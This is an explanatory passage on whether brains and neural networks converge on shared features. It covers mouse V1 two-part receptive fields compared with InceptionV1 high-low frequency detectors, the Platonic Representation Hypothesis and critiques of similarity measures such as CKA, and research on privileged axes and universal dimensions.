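Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, wanted to know how much an image can change while a V1 neuron continues to respond strongly. Neuroscientists had discovered the tolerance of complex cells by testing simple bars and stripes, and such tests can't reveal a tolerance that involves other patterns. Ding and colleagues therefore extended the method of Walker and colleagues, who had used digital twins to find the single most exciting image for each neuron. The experiment had four steps:

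1. They showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of V1 neurons at once with a microscope that detects calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. They showed 5,000 of the photographs once and the other 100 ten times, to measure how reliable each neuron was.
2. They trained digital twins to predict the responses. Each twin had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate weighted sum for each neuron. It also corrected for eye movements, running and the size of the pupil.
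3. They used the twin to synthesise the best image for a neuron, and then 20 images that differed as much as possible but still excited it strongly.
4. They showed the synthesised images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons again.

The median correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise in the recordings, was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. The model therefore predicted about half of the variation that a perfect model could, so the last step was essential.

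In the third step, a program changed the 20 images to minimise

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\min_{i,j}d(I_i,I_j)$$

Here $n$ is 20, $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted response to the best image, and $d$ is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. If the best image has a predicted response of 10, an image that reaches 9 adds no penalty and one that reaches 8 adds 0.05 before averaging. The other term rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set. If it rewarded the average distance instead, the program could have produced a few clusters of nearly identical images.

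### The response of the living neurons

Ding and colleagues tested 500 neurons in eight mice. On average, the varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, compared with the predicted level of about 85 per cent. Some shortfall is normal, because searching for images with high predicted responses also turns up images whose predictions are too high.

An average could hide a few images that worked well and many that failed, so Ding and colleagues showed ten of the images 20 times each to each of 149 neurons in two mice. Only 274 of the 1,490 images produced a response significantly below 85 per cent of the response to the best image. A test with 20 repeats can easily miss a moderate shortfall, however, and they estimated that the typical image reached 64 to 73 per cent of the best image's response.

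The neurons responded more strongly to the varied images than to two other kinds of image that were closer to the best image in pixels, so pixel similarity alone does not explain their responses. Images altered in random directions produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and patches of natural photographs produced 63 per cent. Although mice have poor vision, the varied images did look different to them. A simple classifier could tell from the activity of the whole recorded population which of two such images the mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent.

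### A receptive field in two parts

The 20 images were almost identical for some neurons, as they would be for a simple cell. A few neurons behaved like complex cells, and others responded to any piece of a certain texture. Many had a receptive field with two parts. One part required a particular pattern in a particular place, while the other could contain different pieces of the same texture. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance.

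To test the description, they built new images from it:

$$I=m_V\,T+m_F\,B$$

$B$ is the neuron's best image, and $T$ is a larger sheet of texture synthesised for that neuron. The mask $m_F$ keeps the fixed part of $B$, and $m_V$ fills the rest of the receptive field with a piece of $T$ taken from a different place each time. In living mice, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the freely varied images. Images made entirely of texture produced only 31 per cent, so the two parts together describe these neurons much better than texture alone.

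The textured part of the best image contributed more to the response than the fixed part. When the researchers blanked out the fixed part, the response fell to 74 per cent, and when they blanked out the textured part, it fell to 33 per cent.

A two-part receptive field could also be a measurement error, if the microscope mixed the light from two neighbouring neurons. Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis with electrodes, which detect the electrical impulses directly, and found similar results. For nine of the 14 mice, they had chosen neurons that tolerated more variation than usual, but neurons chosen at random from the reliable, well-predicted ones (about 79 per cent of those recorded) also gave similar results.

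### Frequency differences and object boundaries

Further tests, all in the digital twins, linked the two parts to texture boundaries. For about 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the textured part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part, and for about 5 per cent it preferred lower ones. Even the high frequencies were fairly coarse. In the researchers' artificial test images, each light and dark pair of the finest stripes was nearly 6 degrees wide, about a dozen times the width of the full moon. Background blur in a camera usually affects much finer detail, so the mouse neurons probably respond more to differences in texture than in focus.

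Ding and colleagues then searched more than a million patches from photographs of birds in which people had marked the outline of each bird. For 51 per cent of the neurons, the division of the receptive field matched the edge of the bird better in the patches that most excited the neuron than in random patches, and for 5 per cent it matched worse. But bird photographers usually keep the feathers sharp and the background blurred, so the neurons might have been responding to the texture rather than the bird.

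To separate the effect of objects from that of changes in texture, the researchers made artificial images that kept the outlines of the birds but filled the bird and the background with stripes of different widths. For 99 per cent of the V1 neurons, the image that excited them most contained a boundary, compared with 17 per cent of simulated simple cells and 25 per cent of simulated complex cells. The textured part of the receptive field tended to fall on the finer stripes, whether these were inside the bird or behind it. Like the network's detectors, the neurons seem to detect changes in texture, which later stages of processing could use to find objects.

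The neurons' preference for differences in frequency was weaker than their preference for boundaries. The test had equal numbers of images in which the stripes on the two sides differed in frequency, in angle or in both. If the neurons had responded equally to all three kinds of boundary, two thirds of the boundary images that drove them most strongly would have included a difference in frequency, but 78 per cent did.

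Another test put patches of natural images into one part of the receptive field and left the other unchanged. Lower frequencies in the fixed part and higher ones in the textured part tended to raise the predicted response, but the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09. Frequency alone therefore explains very little of the response, and the particular pattern seems to matter much more.

### How close the two features are

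| | High-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 | Two-part neuron in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine textures in general | Different pieces of a preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Coarse patterns in general | A particular pattern in a fixed place |
| Difference in frequency | Defines the feature | Present in about 77 per cent of neurons, according to the digital twins |
| How common | 15 of the layer's 256 units | A matter of degree across much of the population |
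| Inputs | Fine-texture and coarse-pattern units | Unknown |

The textured side of the mouse neurons matches high-low frequency detectors more closely than the fixed side does. When Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one synthesised for another neuron, the response in living mice fell only to 74 per cent, so the neurons accept a fairly wide range of textures. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of natural images reduced the response to 55 per cent. A high-low frequency detector should tolerate many replacements for the fixed pattern as long as they are smooth, but the random pieces were not all smooth, so this comparison may overstate the difference between the mouse neurons and the detectors.

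The two features may serve a similar function without being the same. The two sides of an image with a dark blob beside a striped texture differ in frequency, but a neuron that prefers this image need not respond to a pale blob beside the same texture. The network's detector is more general. Ding and colleagues compared their results with the published description of the detectors. A direct comparison would put the network's 15 units through the same four steps as the neurons, and would show mice the images that excite those units most.

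Olah and colleagues also wanted to see the same connections, but the mouse evidence for them is thin. Ding and colleagues studied wiring in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse's visual cortex with a microscopic reconstruction of its connections. They compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with pairs that ran close together without connecting. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending neuron, and the difference was slightly larger in the connected pairs (0.16) than in the unconnected ones (0.14), on a scale where a simple cell scores 0 and a complex cell 1. But the 706 pairs came from only 19 sending neurons. To compare the circuit with InceptionV1's, researchers would need to know many of the inputs to a single two-part neuron and whether they divide into fine-texture and coarse-pattern groups.

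### What the twin and the photographs could have contributed

The digital twin is itself a convolutional network, which the researchers fitted to neural responses to ImageNet photographs. If such networks tend to represent boundaries between textures, the twin might show this preference even if the neurons don't. Unlike InceptionV1, the twin was trained to predict neural activity, without object labels. But the two networks had similar designs and were trained on similar photographs, and a comparison with an animal is supposed to rule out both as explanations for shared features.

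The simulated cells are the best control for this. Ding and colleagues calculated how ideal simple and complex cells would respond to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, added noise, and trained twins of the usual design on the results. The images synthesised from these twins were Gabor patterns, as expected, and most of the simulated cells preferred uniform stripes to a boundary. The procedure therefore doesn't make every neuron look like a boundary detector. The researchers did not simulate neurons with more complicated preferences, such as for corners, and the procedure could still misrepresent those.

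They also built the twin with a different network design, and it gave similar images for the same neurons. In three more mice, they trained a model on responses to film clips, used it to predict responses to the photographs, and fitted the usual twin to those predictions. The resulting scores for how much of the receptive field tolerates shifts had a correlation of 0.66 with those from the standard method. The varied images again excited the living neurons, producing 80 per cent of the response to the best image. The photographs were still used in the middle step, so this check reduces the dependence on ImageNet but does not remove it.

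The recordings from living mice show that the two-part structure is not an artifact of the twin. Images built from a fixed pattern and a shifting texture excited the real neurons nearly as much as the freely varied images did, which would not have happened if the structure existed only in the twin. Ding and colleagues tested the difference in frequency and the link to object boundaries only in the twins, so these properties, which make the neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors, could still be artifacts. Showing mice the striped images with bird outlines while recording from the same neurons would test both properties directly.

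Andreas Tolias, one of the study's senior researchers, said in the University of Göttingen's announcement that these are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background. Other experiments have shown that mice can use texture to do this, but nobody has shown that they rely on the two-part neurons.

### A prediction made before the observation

The neuroscientists' suggestion, which Olah and colleagues reported, dates from March 2020, and Schubert and colleagues described the feature in detail in January 2021. The mouse results first appeared two years later. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023) summarised the two-part receptive fields and their link to frequency differences without mentioning the network feature.

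The mouse researchers nevertheless drew the connection themselves. In a revised version with the same title, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) wrote of a "striking resemblance" to the detectors of Schubert and colleagues. In their summary, they suggested that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The more restrained version published in 2026 describes a close parallel, suggests that the feature "may be" common to both kinds of system, and no longer mentions networks in its summary.

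The mouse researchers let the program search freely, so they could not have produced the match by testing only the images that the prediction favoured. But nobody had specified what would count as a match. The 2020 suggestion named no species, brain area or proportion of neurons, and it did not say whether a neuron with a fixed pattern on one side would qualify. Many possible results would therefore have fit the prediction, and few would have counted against it.

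The mouse neurons were also only partly surprising. In 1993 Yi-Xiong Zhou and Curtis Baker reported neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to borders where the contrast of a fine pattern changes but the average brightness does not. A neuroscientist who had never heard of InceptionV1 might therefore have expected some kind of texture-boundary neuron in mice. The two-part structure was new, but Schubert and colleagues had not predicted it. The mouse study is good evidence that brains and networks both detect changes in texture, but only moderate evidence that they share this particular detector, so it only partly passes the test that Olah and colleagues proposed.

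### Monkeys and people

Nobody has shown that monkeys or people have these two-part neurons. Ding and colleagues say that researchers still need to make the comparison with other primates, and that V1 is organised differently in mice and monkeys. Walker and colleagues had suggested that mice extract complicated features unusually early, so any such neurons in monkeys might be in a later visual area.

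An older experiment gives some reason for doubt. Yasmine El-Shamayleh and Anthony Movshon reported in 2011 that few neurons in macaque V2, the area after V1, were selective for the angle of shapes defined only by texture. But they did not design their textures to test a difference between fine and coarse patterns, or search freely for each neuron's preferred images. Karantzas and colleagues have since built digital twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4, which makes the same search possible in monkeys.

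In people, the evidence comes from perception. Victor Klymenko and Naomi Weisstein found in 1986 that when two neighbouring regions differ in frequency, people tend to see the finer one as the object and the coarser one as the background. This is consistent with the visual system using frequency to separate objects from their surroundings, but many kinds of neuron could produce the same effect.

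## Whether all capable models converge, and how much of the agreement is chance

Finding the same curve detector or texture-boundary detector in different networks takes a lot of work, so the evidence about individual features comes from only a few networks. To compare dozens or hundreds of networks, researchers usually look at whole layers instead. These comparisons have led to the much broader claim that capable AI models of every kind, including those that only process text, are coming to represent the world in the same way.

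### Comparing whole representations

Two networks rarely have the same number of units, and there is no reason to expect the fifth unit of one to correspond to the fifth unit of the other. Researchers get around this by comparing which images produce similar activity in each network. They run the same images through both networks and record the activity of one layer in each. For each network, they make a table of how similar the activity is for every pair of images, and then they compare the two tables. The same procedure can be used to compare a brain with a network.

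A widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. After subtracting each unit's average response, let $K_{ij}$ be the sum, over all units of one network, of the response to image $i$ times the response to image $j$. Let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity for the other network. Then

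$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two tables match apart from an overall scale. CKA is a global measure because every pair of images contributes to it, including pairs that are far apart.

A local measure considers only each image's closest neighbours. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ images nearest to image $i$ in systems A and B, the shared-neighbour score is the average fraction that the two sets have in common:

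$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that each system has a single unit, which responds to six photographs as follows:

| Photograph | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Wolf 2 | 5 | 21 |
| Car 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Car 2 | 21 | 5 |

In both systems, the nearest neighbour of each photograph is the other one of the same kind, so the shared-neighbour score with $k=1$ is 1, the maximum. But system A puts the wolves close to the dogs, while system B puts the cars close to the dogs. CKA for these numbers is only 0.02.

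### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models supposedly infer the reality that casts them.

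For part of their evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various designs, training images and training tasks. They grouped the models by how well they did on a collection of visual tasks, and measured how many nearest neighbours the models shared on photographs from the Places dataset. Models that solved more of the tasks agreed more with one another, while weak models differed in many ways.

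The more surprising comparison was between vision models and language models. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and their captions to the language models, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours had captions that were neighbours too. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, agreed most with the language models, but it agreed less after further training on naming objects.

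They suggest three reasons for this. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all the tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. And training tends to find simple solutions. This tendency may be stronger in larger networks, which would keep a huge model from solving the same tasks in a needlessly elaborate way.

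To show where this could lead, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made up of separate events. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Its best solution is to represent observations $a$ and $b$ so that the product of their representations equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This number measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If they would occur together in 1 per cent of cases by chance but actually do so in 5 per cent, the number is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the table of these numbers is the same for pictures and for text, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities.

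Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note that words cannot fully convey a solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. Agreement increased when they used more detailed captions, as their argument predicts. But people's interests shape what captions mention, as well as the labels and photographs that vision models learn from. Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

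Agreement between images and text was also low in absolute terms. The highest shared-neighbour score was 0.16, so on average a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Scores that rise with width and depth

The size of an agreement score doesn't show how far it is above chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two common practices inflate agreement scores, and inflate them more for larger models. Since larger models also tend to be more capable, this inflation can look like convergence among capable models.

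The width of the layers is one source of inflation. Over a limited number of images, the responses of two unrelated units will almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. CKA squares these accidental relationships and adds them up, so positive and negative ones do not cancel. If all the units are independent and vary equally, the sum for layers of $d_x$ and $d_y$ units tested on $n$ images averages $d_xd_y/(n-1)$. For two layers of equal width $d$, this makes the expected CKA of completely unrelated systems roughly

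$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 images, the chance baseline is 0.16 for layers of 192 uncorrelated units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Units in real networks are correlated, so the baseline is usually lower, but it still rises with layer width.

The other source is the search for a matching layer. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers often compare all of them and report the best pair. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from two layers per model to 128 raises $M$ from 4 to 16,384, which increases this limit by a factor of 2.6. In simulations with pure noise, the best score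 rose with the number of layers.

### The permutation baseline

Gröger and colleagues correct for width by shuffling the images of one system, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other system's response to a bridge. The shuffle keeps the width of each layer and the correlations between its units, and destroys only the match between the two systems. They repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold $\tau$ that chance scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

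$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. Perfect agreement remains 1.

Correcting for the layer search requires repeating it on shuffled data. For each shuffle, the program reorders the images the same way in every layer, recalculates the scores for all pairs of layers and keeps the highest. After all the shuffles, it compares the real maximum with the shuffled ones. In the simulations, correcting each pair separately and then picking the best one still gave inflated results.

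Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 of the captioned Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that finds the best rotation of one representation onto the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Most of the apparent global convergence was therefore a by-product of model size, though some correlation remained.

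For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The chance level of this measure is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 images, and it does not depend on the width of the layers. Chance therefore inflated the scores very little, and the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16, is far above this baseline. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which things are near one another, but not on the full set of distances between them. The language models in this test date from 2022 and 2023, so the test does not show whether the trend continues among the most capable current systems.

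Shuffling can rule out chance as the reason two systems agree, but it can't show that they respond to the same feature. If all the animals in a set of photographs stand on grass, a system that responds to animals and a system that responds to green will agree about which photographs are alike, and shuffling will show that their agreement is not due to chance. To tell the two systems apart, researchers would need photographs of animals on snow and of grass without animals.

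### Shared relations and shared distances

The contrast between local and global agreement may be misleading, because the measures also differ in how they treat distance. Shared-neighbour scores ignore how far apart the neighbours are, whereas CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distance.

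Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the images. The score is the fraction of links that two systems' trees share, regardless of the links' lengths. After the permutation correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

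That conclusion is probably too strong, because much of a spanning tree is local. The tree always includes the link from each image to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. In the example with dogs, wolves and cars, the trees of systems A and B share three of their five links, although the systems disagree about everything beyond the nearest neighbour. This overlap also helps explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. A stricter test would leave out the nearest-neighbour links and compare only the longer ones that join separate groups.

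You and colleagues then required shared links to have similar lengths. Each link counted with the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two systems, after scaling, and $\tau$ is now a tolerance for mismatch. For a link that is 10 per cent longer in one system, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau=0.01$.

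| Tolerance $\tau$ | Local agreement that remains (%) | Spanning-tree agreement that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter rule can only lower the weights, and a rule that gives almost no weight to a 10 per cent mismatch is very strict. The better evidence is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter. Larger models agree more than smaller ones about which images belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart the images are. The pattern held with another distance measure and with video models.

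### When vision models come to agree

Agreement between vision models and language models is only indirect evidence about visual features, since a language model has no edge or curve detectors. Comparisons between vision models are more direct. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared convolutional networks that differed in their random starting weights or design. Agreement was highest in the early layers and declined with depth, but trained networks still agreed much more than untrained ones, especially in the deep layers.

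They also tested the networks on 17 sets of altered or unusual images. The early layers agreed about as much as on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers diverged, so a high score for deep layers may hold only for images like those in the test. Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks trained on different image collections have similar early layers but different later ones. Both results fit the evidence about individual features, which is strongest for edges and gets weaker as features become more elaborate.

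The timing of the agreement is a problem for part of the Platonic argument. If networks agree because few representations can solve a hard task, agreement should grow as they get better at it. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of the agreement had appeared by the end of the first pass through the training images, when the networks were still far from their final accuracy. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the images and the design of the networks matter more than the final solution to the task.

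However, one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million photographs, so a network has already learned a lot about objects by then. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their measures may miss changes later in training. The result makes the task a less likely explanation for the overall agreement, but it does not show whether the agreement comes from the structure of images in general or from the particular photographs that the networks had in common.

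### Same distances, different features

Even perfect agreement about distances would not show that two networks break images down into the same features. Suppose that one network has a unit for fur and a unit for wheels. A second network has two units that mix them:

$$u_1=\frac{\text{fur}+\text{wheels}}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{\text{wheels}-\text{fur}}{\sqrt2}$$

| Photograph | Fur unit | Wheel unit | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
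|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dog in a car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we plot the photographs as points, with one unit on each axis, the second network's plot is the first one turned by 45 degrees. Turning a plot does not change the distances between points, so the dog and the car are 1.41 apart in both networks. CKA, shared neighbours and spanning trees all give a perfect score, even though the second network has no unit for fur or for wheels. Predicting brain responses from weighted sums of units cannot tell the two networks apart either, because the weights can undo the rotation.

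The mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis also allows two networks to reach the endpoint that Huh and colleagues describe without having any unit in common. In their idealised world, the best solution fixes only the inner products between representations, and rotating all the representations together leaves these unchanged.

If a feature can be a direction rather than a single unit, the fur feature still exists in the second network, as a direction halfway between two axes. Every other mixture of fur and wheels also has a direction, and the distances do not distinguish the fur direction from the rest. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as the direction's sparse activity or its effect on later layers, to call fur one of the parts into which a network divides images.

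A low score can also mislead. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that measures based on tables of similarities depend on how many copies of each feature a network has. The CKA formula gives a score of only about 0.20 to two networks with the same 100 features, all uncorrelated and equally strong, when the only difference is that one network has 100 copies of one feature.

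### Evidence for preferred axes

Researchers can measure whether networks agree on their individual units, beyond what a rotation would preserve. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced a stricter score that pairs up individual units and, when two networks differ in size, lets a unit divide its match among several others. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) used methods of this kind, treating each unit's response as an axis. It found that these axes, which it calls privileged, were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks. In brain scans, an axis is the response of a voxel, which contains many cells, so the match with brains is not always a match between single cells.

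Kapoor and colleagues tested the axes of convolutional networks directly. They paired the units of two networks of the same design and recorded how well the pairs matched. They then applied a random rotation to one network's responses and paired the units again. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the layers of each network.

| Network | With its own units | After a random rotation |
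|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

If the units were arbitrary mixtures, the rotation would not have changed the score. It almost always lowered it, so these networks do agree on their axes to some extent. But the scores after rotation are still high, considering that the rotated units are random mixtures. This is probably because a few strong patterns dominate some layers, so that almost any mixture in one network matches something in the other. The raw matching score therefore overstates how many features the networks share, and the drop after rotation is a better guide. In a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the average drop was about 15 per cent.

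A likely reason for the preferred axes is the step that replaces negative totals with zero. This step doesn't change the values of the fur and wheel units, because none of them is negative. The rotation to $u_1$ and $u_2$ keeps the distance between the dog and the car at 1.41, but the step then turns the dog's −0.71 into 0 and shrinks that distance to 0.71.

Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose that the activity of two networks matches up to a linear transformation, in a layer and in the next one, with the zeroing step in between. Then every unit whose zeroing affects the result must correspond to a single unit of the other network, apart from a change of scale. The fraction of matching units in a layer is at least

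$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units and $m$ is the smallest number that the task requires. If a task needs at least 60 units, the theorem guarantees that 60 per cent match in a layer of 100 units, but only 6 per cent in a layer of 1,000.

A further theorem extends the match from the last layer back towards the first. It assumes that the networks are minimal, with no redundant units, and that training does not lead to certain rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, but they leave to future work whether real networks and brains meet the conditions. The theorems also assume a shared task, so they would explain preferred axes by the task and the zeroing step together, rather than by the structure of images alone. The matching units need not be simple either, since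 two networks could both have a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the axes are useful. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small networks to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs, while also rewarding them for either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. Those rewarded for matching were more accurate, whichever layer the reward applied to, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. But matching may have helped only because the reference network's activity contains information about how to classify the images. Rewarding some networks for matching a rotated copy of the reference would provide the same information without its axes, showing how much the axes themselves contribute.

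Kapoor and colleagues found no preferred axes in vision transformers. Rotating one network's responses did not significantly change how well the units matched. However, they examined only the class token, a list of numbers in which a transformer gathers information about the whole image. The class token belongs to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts no preferred axes there, but it does predict them for the hidden units inside each block, where a nonlinear step acts on each unit separately. Repeating the rotation test on those units would show whether transformers lack shared axes or have them elsewhere.

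## Dimensions shared by many networks, monkey cortex and human judgement

A similarity score for a whole layer measures how similar two networks are, but not what they have in common. To find out, researchers break each layer's activity into separate dimensions and check which ones reappear in other networks. A dimension is an axis along which a network orders images, for example from no food to a close-up of a meal. It is universal if many networks order the same images in the same way. Some universal dimensions also help predict activity in visual cortex and people's judgements about which objects are alike.

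### Universality and similarity to the brain

Chen and Bonner scored almost 240,000 dimensions from 68 networks. The dimensions were the principal components of each layer's activity, the first being the weighted mix of units that varies most across images. They first reduced each unit to its highest response anywhere in the image, so the dimensions can describe what an image contains but not where those things are.

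They scored the dimensions on 872 photographs of everyday scenes that eight people had also seen in a brain scanner. For each dimension, a program searched for the weighted mix of another network's units that best reproduced it, and then tested that mix on photographs it had not used in the search. If $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between the actual values of dimension $d$ and the values predicted from network $j$, and $b_{d,p}$ is the same correlation for predictions from the brain scans of person $p$, the two scores are

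$$U_d=\operatorname{median}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,m}),\qquad B_d=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{p=1}^{8}b_{d,p}$$

A dimension that three other networks predict at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a universality of 0.8. Most dimensions scored close to zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, but a small group scored high on both. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures.

| Networks | What varies | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation after allowing for strength |
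|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18 | Random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 image classifiers | Design | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50 | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18 | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column adjusts for the strength of each component, because components that vary a lot across images tend to be easier to predict from anything. Strength accounts for much of the relation but not all of it. The untrained networks have the highest correlations, but their shared dimensions resembled the brain much less than those of trained networks did.

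Very few dimensions matched the brain well but appeared in only some of the networks. This makes it less likely that the match depends on a particular design or task. However, the networks with 19 different designs all learned to name the objects in ImageNet, and the networks trained on nine different tasks all had the same design and learned from ImageNet photographs. Chen and Bonner varied the photographs only in a preliminary test of four networks, which had learned from different kinds of picture, including faces and places. These networks also shared some dimensions, and the shared ones were again the most similar to the brain.

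Universal dimensions occurred at every depth. In the next-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated with similarities between their captions at 0.37. The correlation was zero for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 in untrained networks, where the shared dimensions mostly followed broad changes in brightness.

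### Whether the shared core has fewer than ten dimensions

Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten most universal dimensions of each network, and later only five, and compared the resulting table of image similarities with the tables from the brain scans. The match got slightly better for all three sets of trained networks, although one would expect it to get much worse.

Networks and brains may have only a handful of dimensions in common, or the measure may be unable to detect more. The best evidence for the second interpretation comes from the same laboratory and the same collection of brain scans. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) looked for every dimension, however weak, of brain activity that responds reliably to pictures. They found directions in which two sets of responses varied together on one group of photographs,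 then checked whether they still did so on new photographs. If the two sets have nothing in common, the expected covariance on the new photographs is zero.

When they compared repeated viewings by the same person, they detected a signal from the first dimension to nearly the ten-thousandth. The variance fell steadily with rank $k$, roughly as $k^{-1.6}$, with no cutoff. Between different people, who had only 766 photographs in common, they detected a shared signal from the first dimension to slightly past the hundredth. To find it, they had to rotate one person's activity to fit the other's. When they instead assumed that the same place in two brains does the same job, they found only about ten shared dimensions.

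A table of similarities hides most of this because it gives strong dimensions so much weight. Let $a_k(i)$ be the value of image $i$ on dimension $k$, and suppose that the dimensions are uncorrelated and average zero, with variances $\lambda_k$. The similarity of two images, and its variance over pairs of different images, are then

$$K_{ij}=\sum_k a_k(i)\,a_k(j),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(K_{ij})=\sum_k\lambda_k^2$$

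Each dimension contributes to the table in proportion to the square of its variance. If $\lambda_k=k^{-1.6}$, the first ten dimensions account for about 82 per cent of the variation in brain activity but 99.8 per cent of the variation in the table. Chen and Bonner calculated similarity slightly differently, from correlations, but strong dimensions dominate that version too. Gauthaman and colleagues confirmed this by reducing one person's brain activity to its ten strongest components. The similarity score between that person and another barely changed, although the two people shared far more than ten dimensions.

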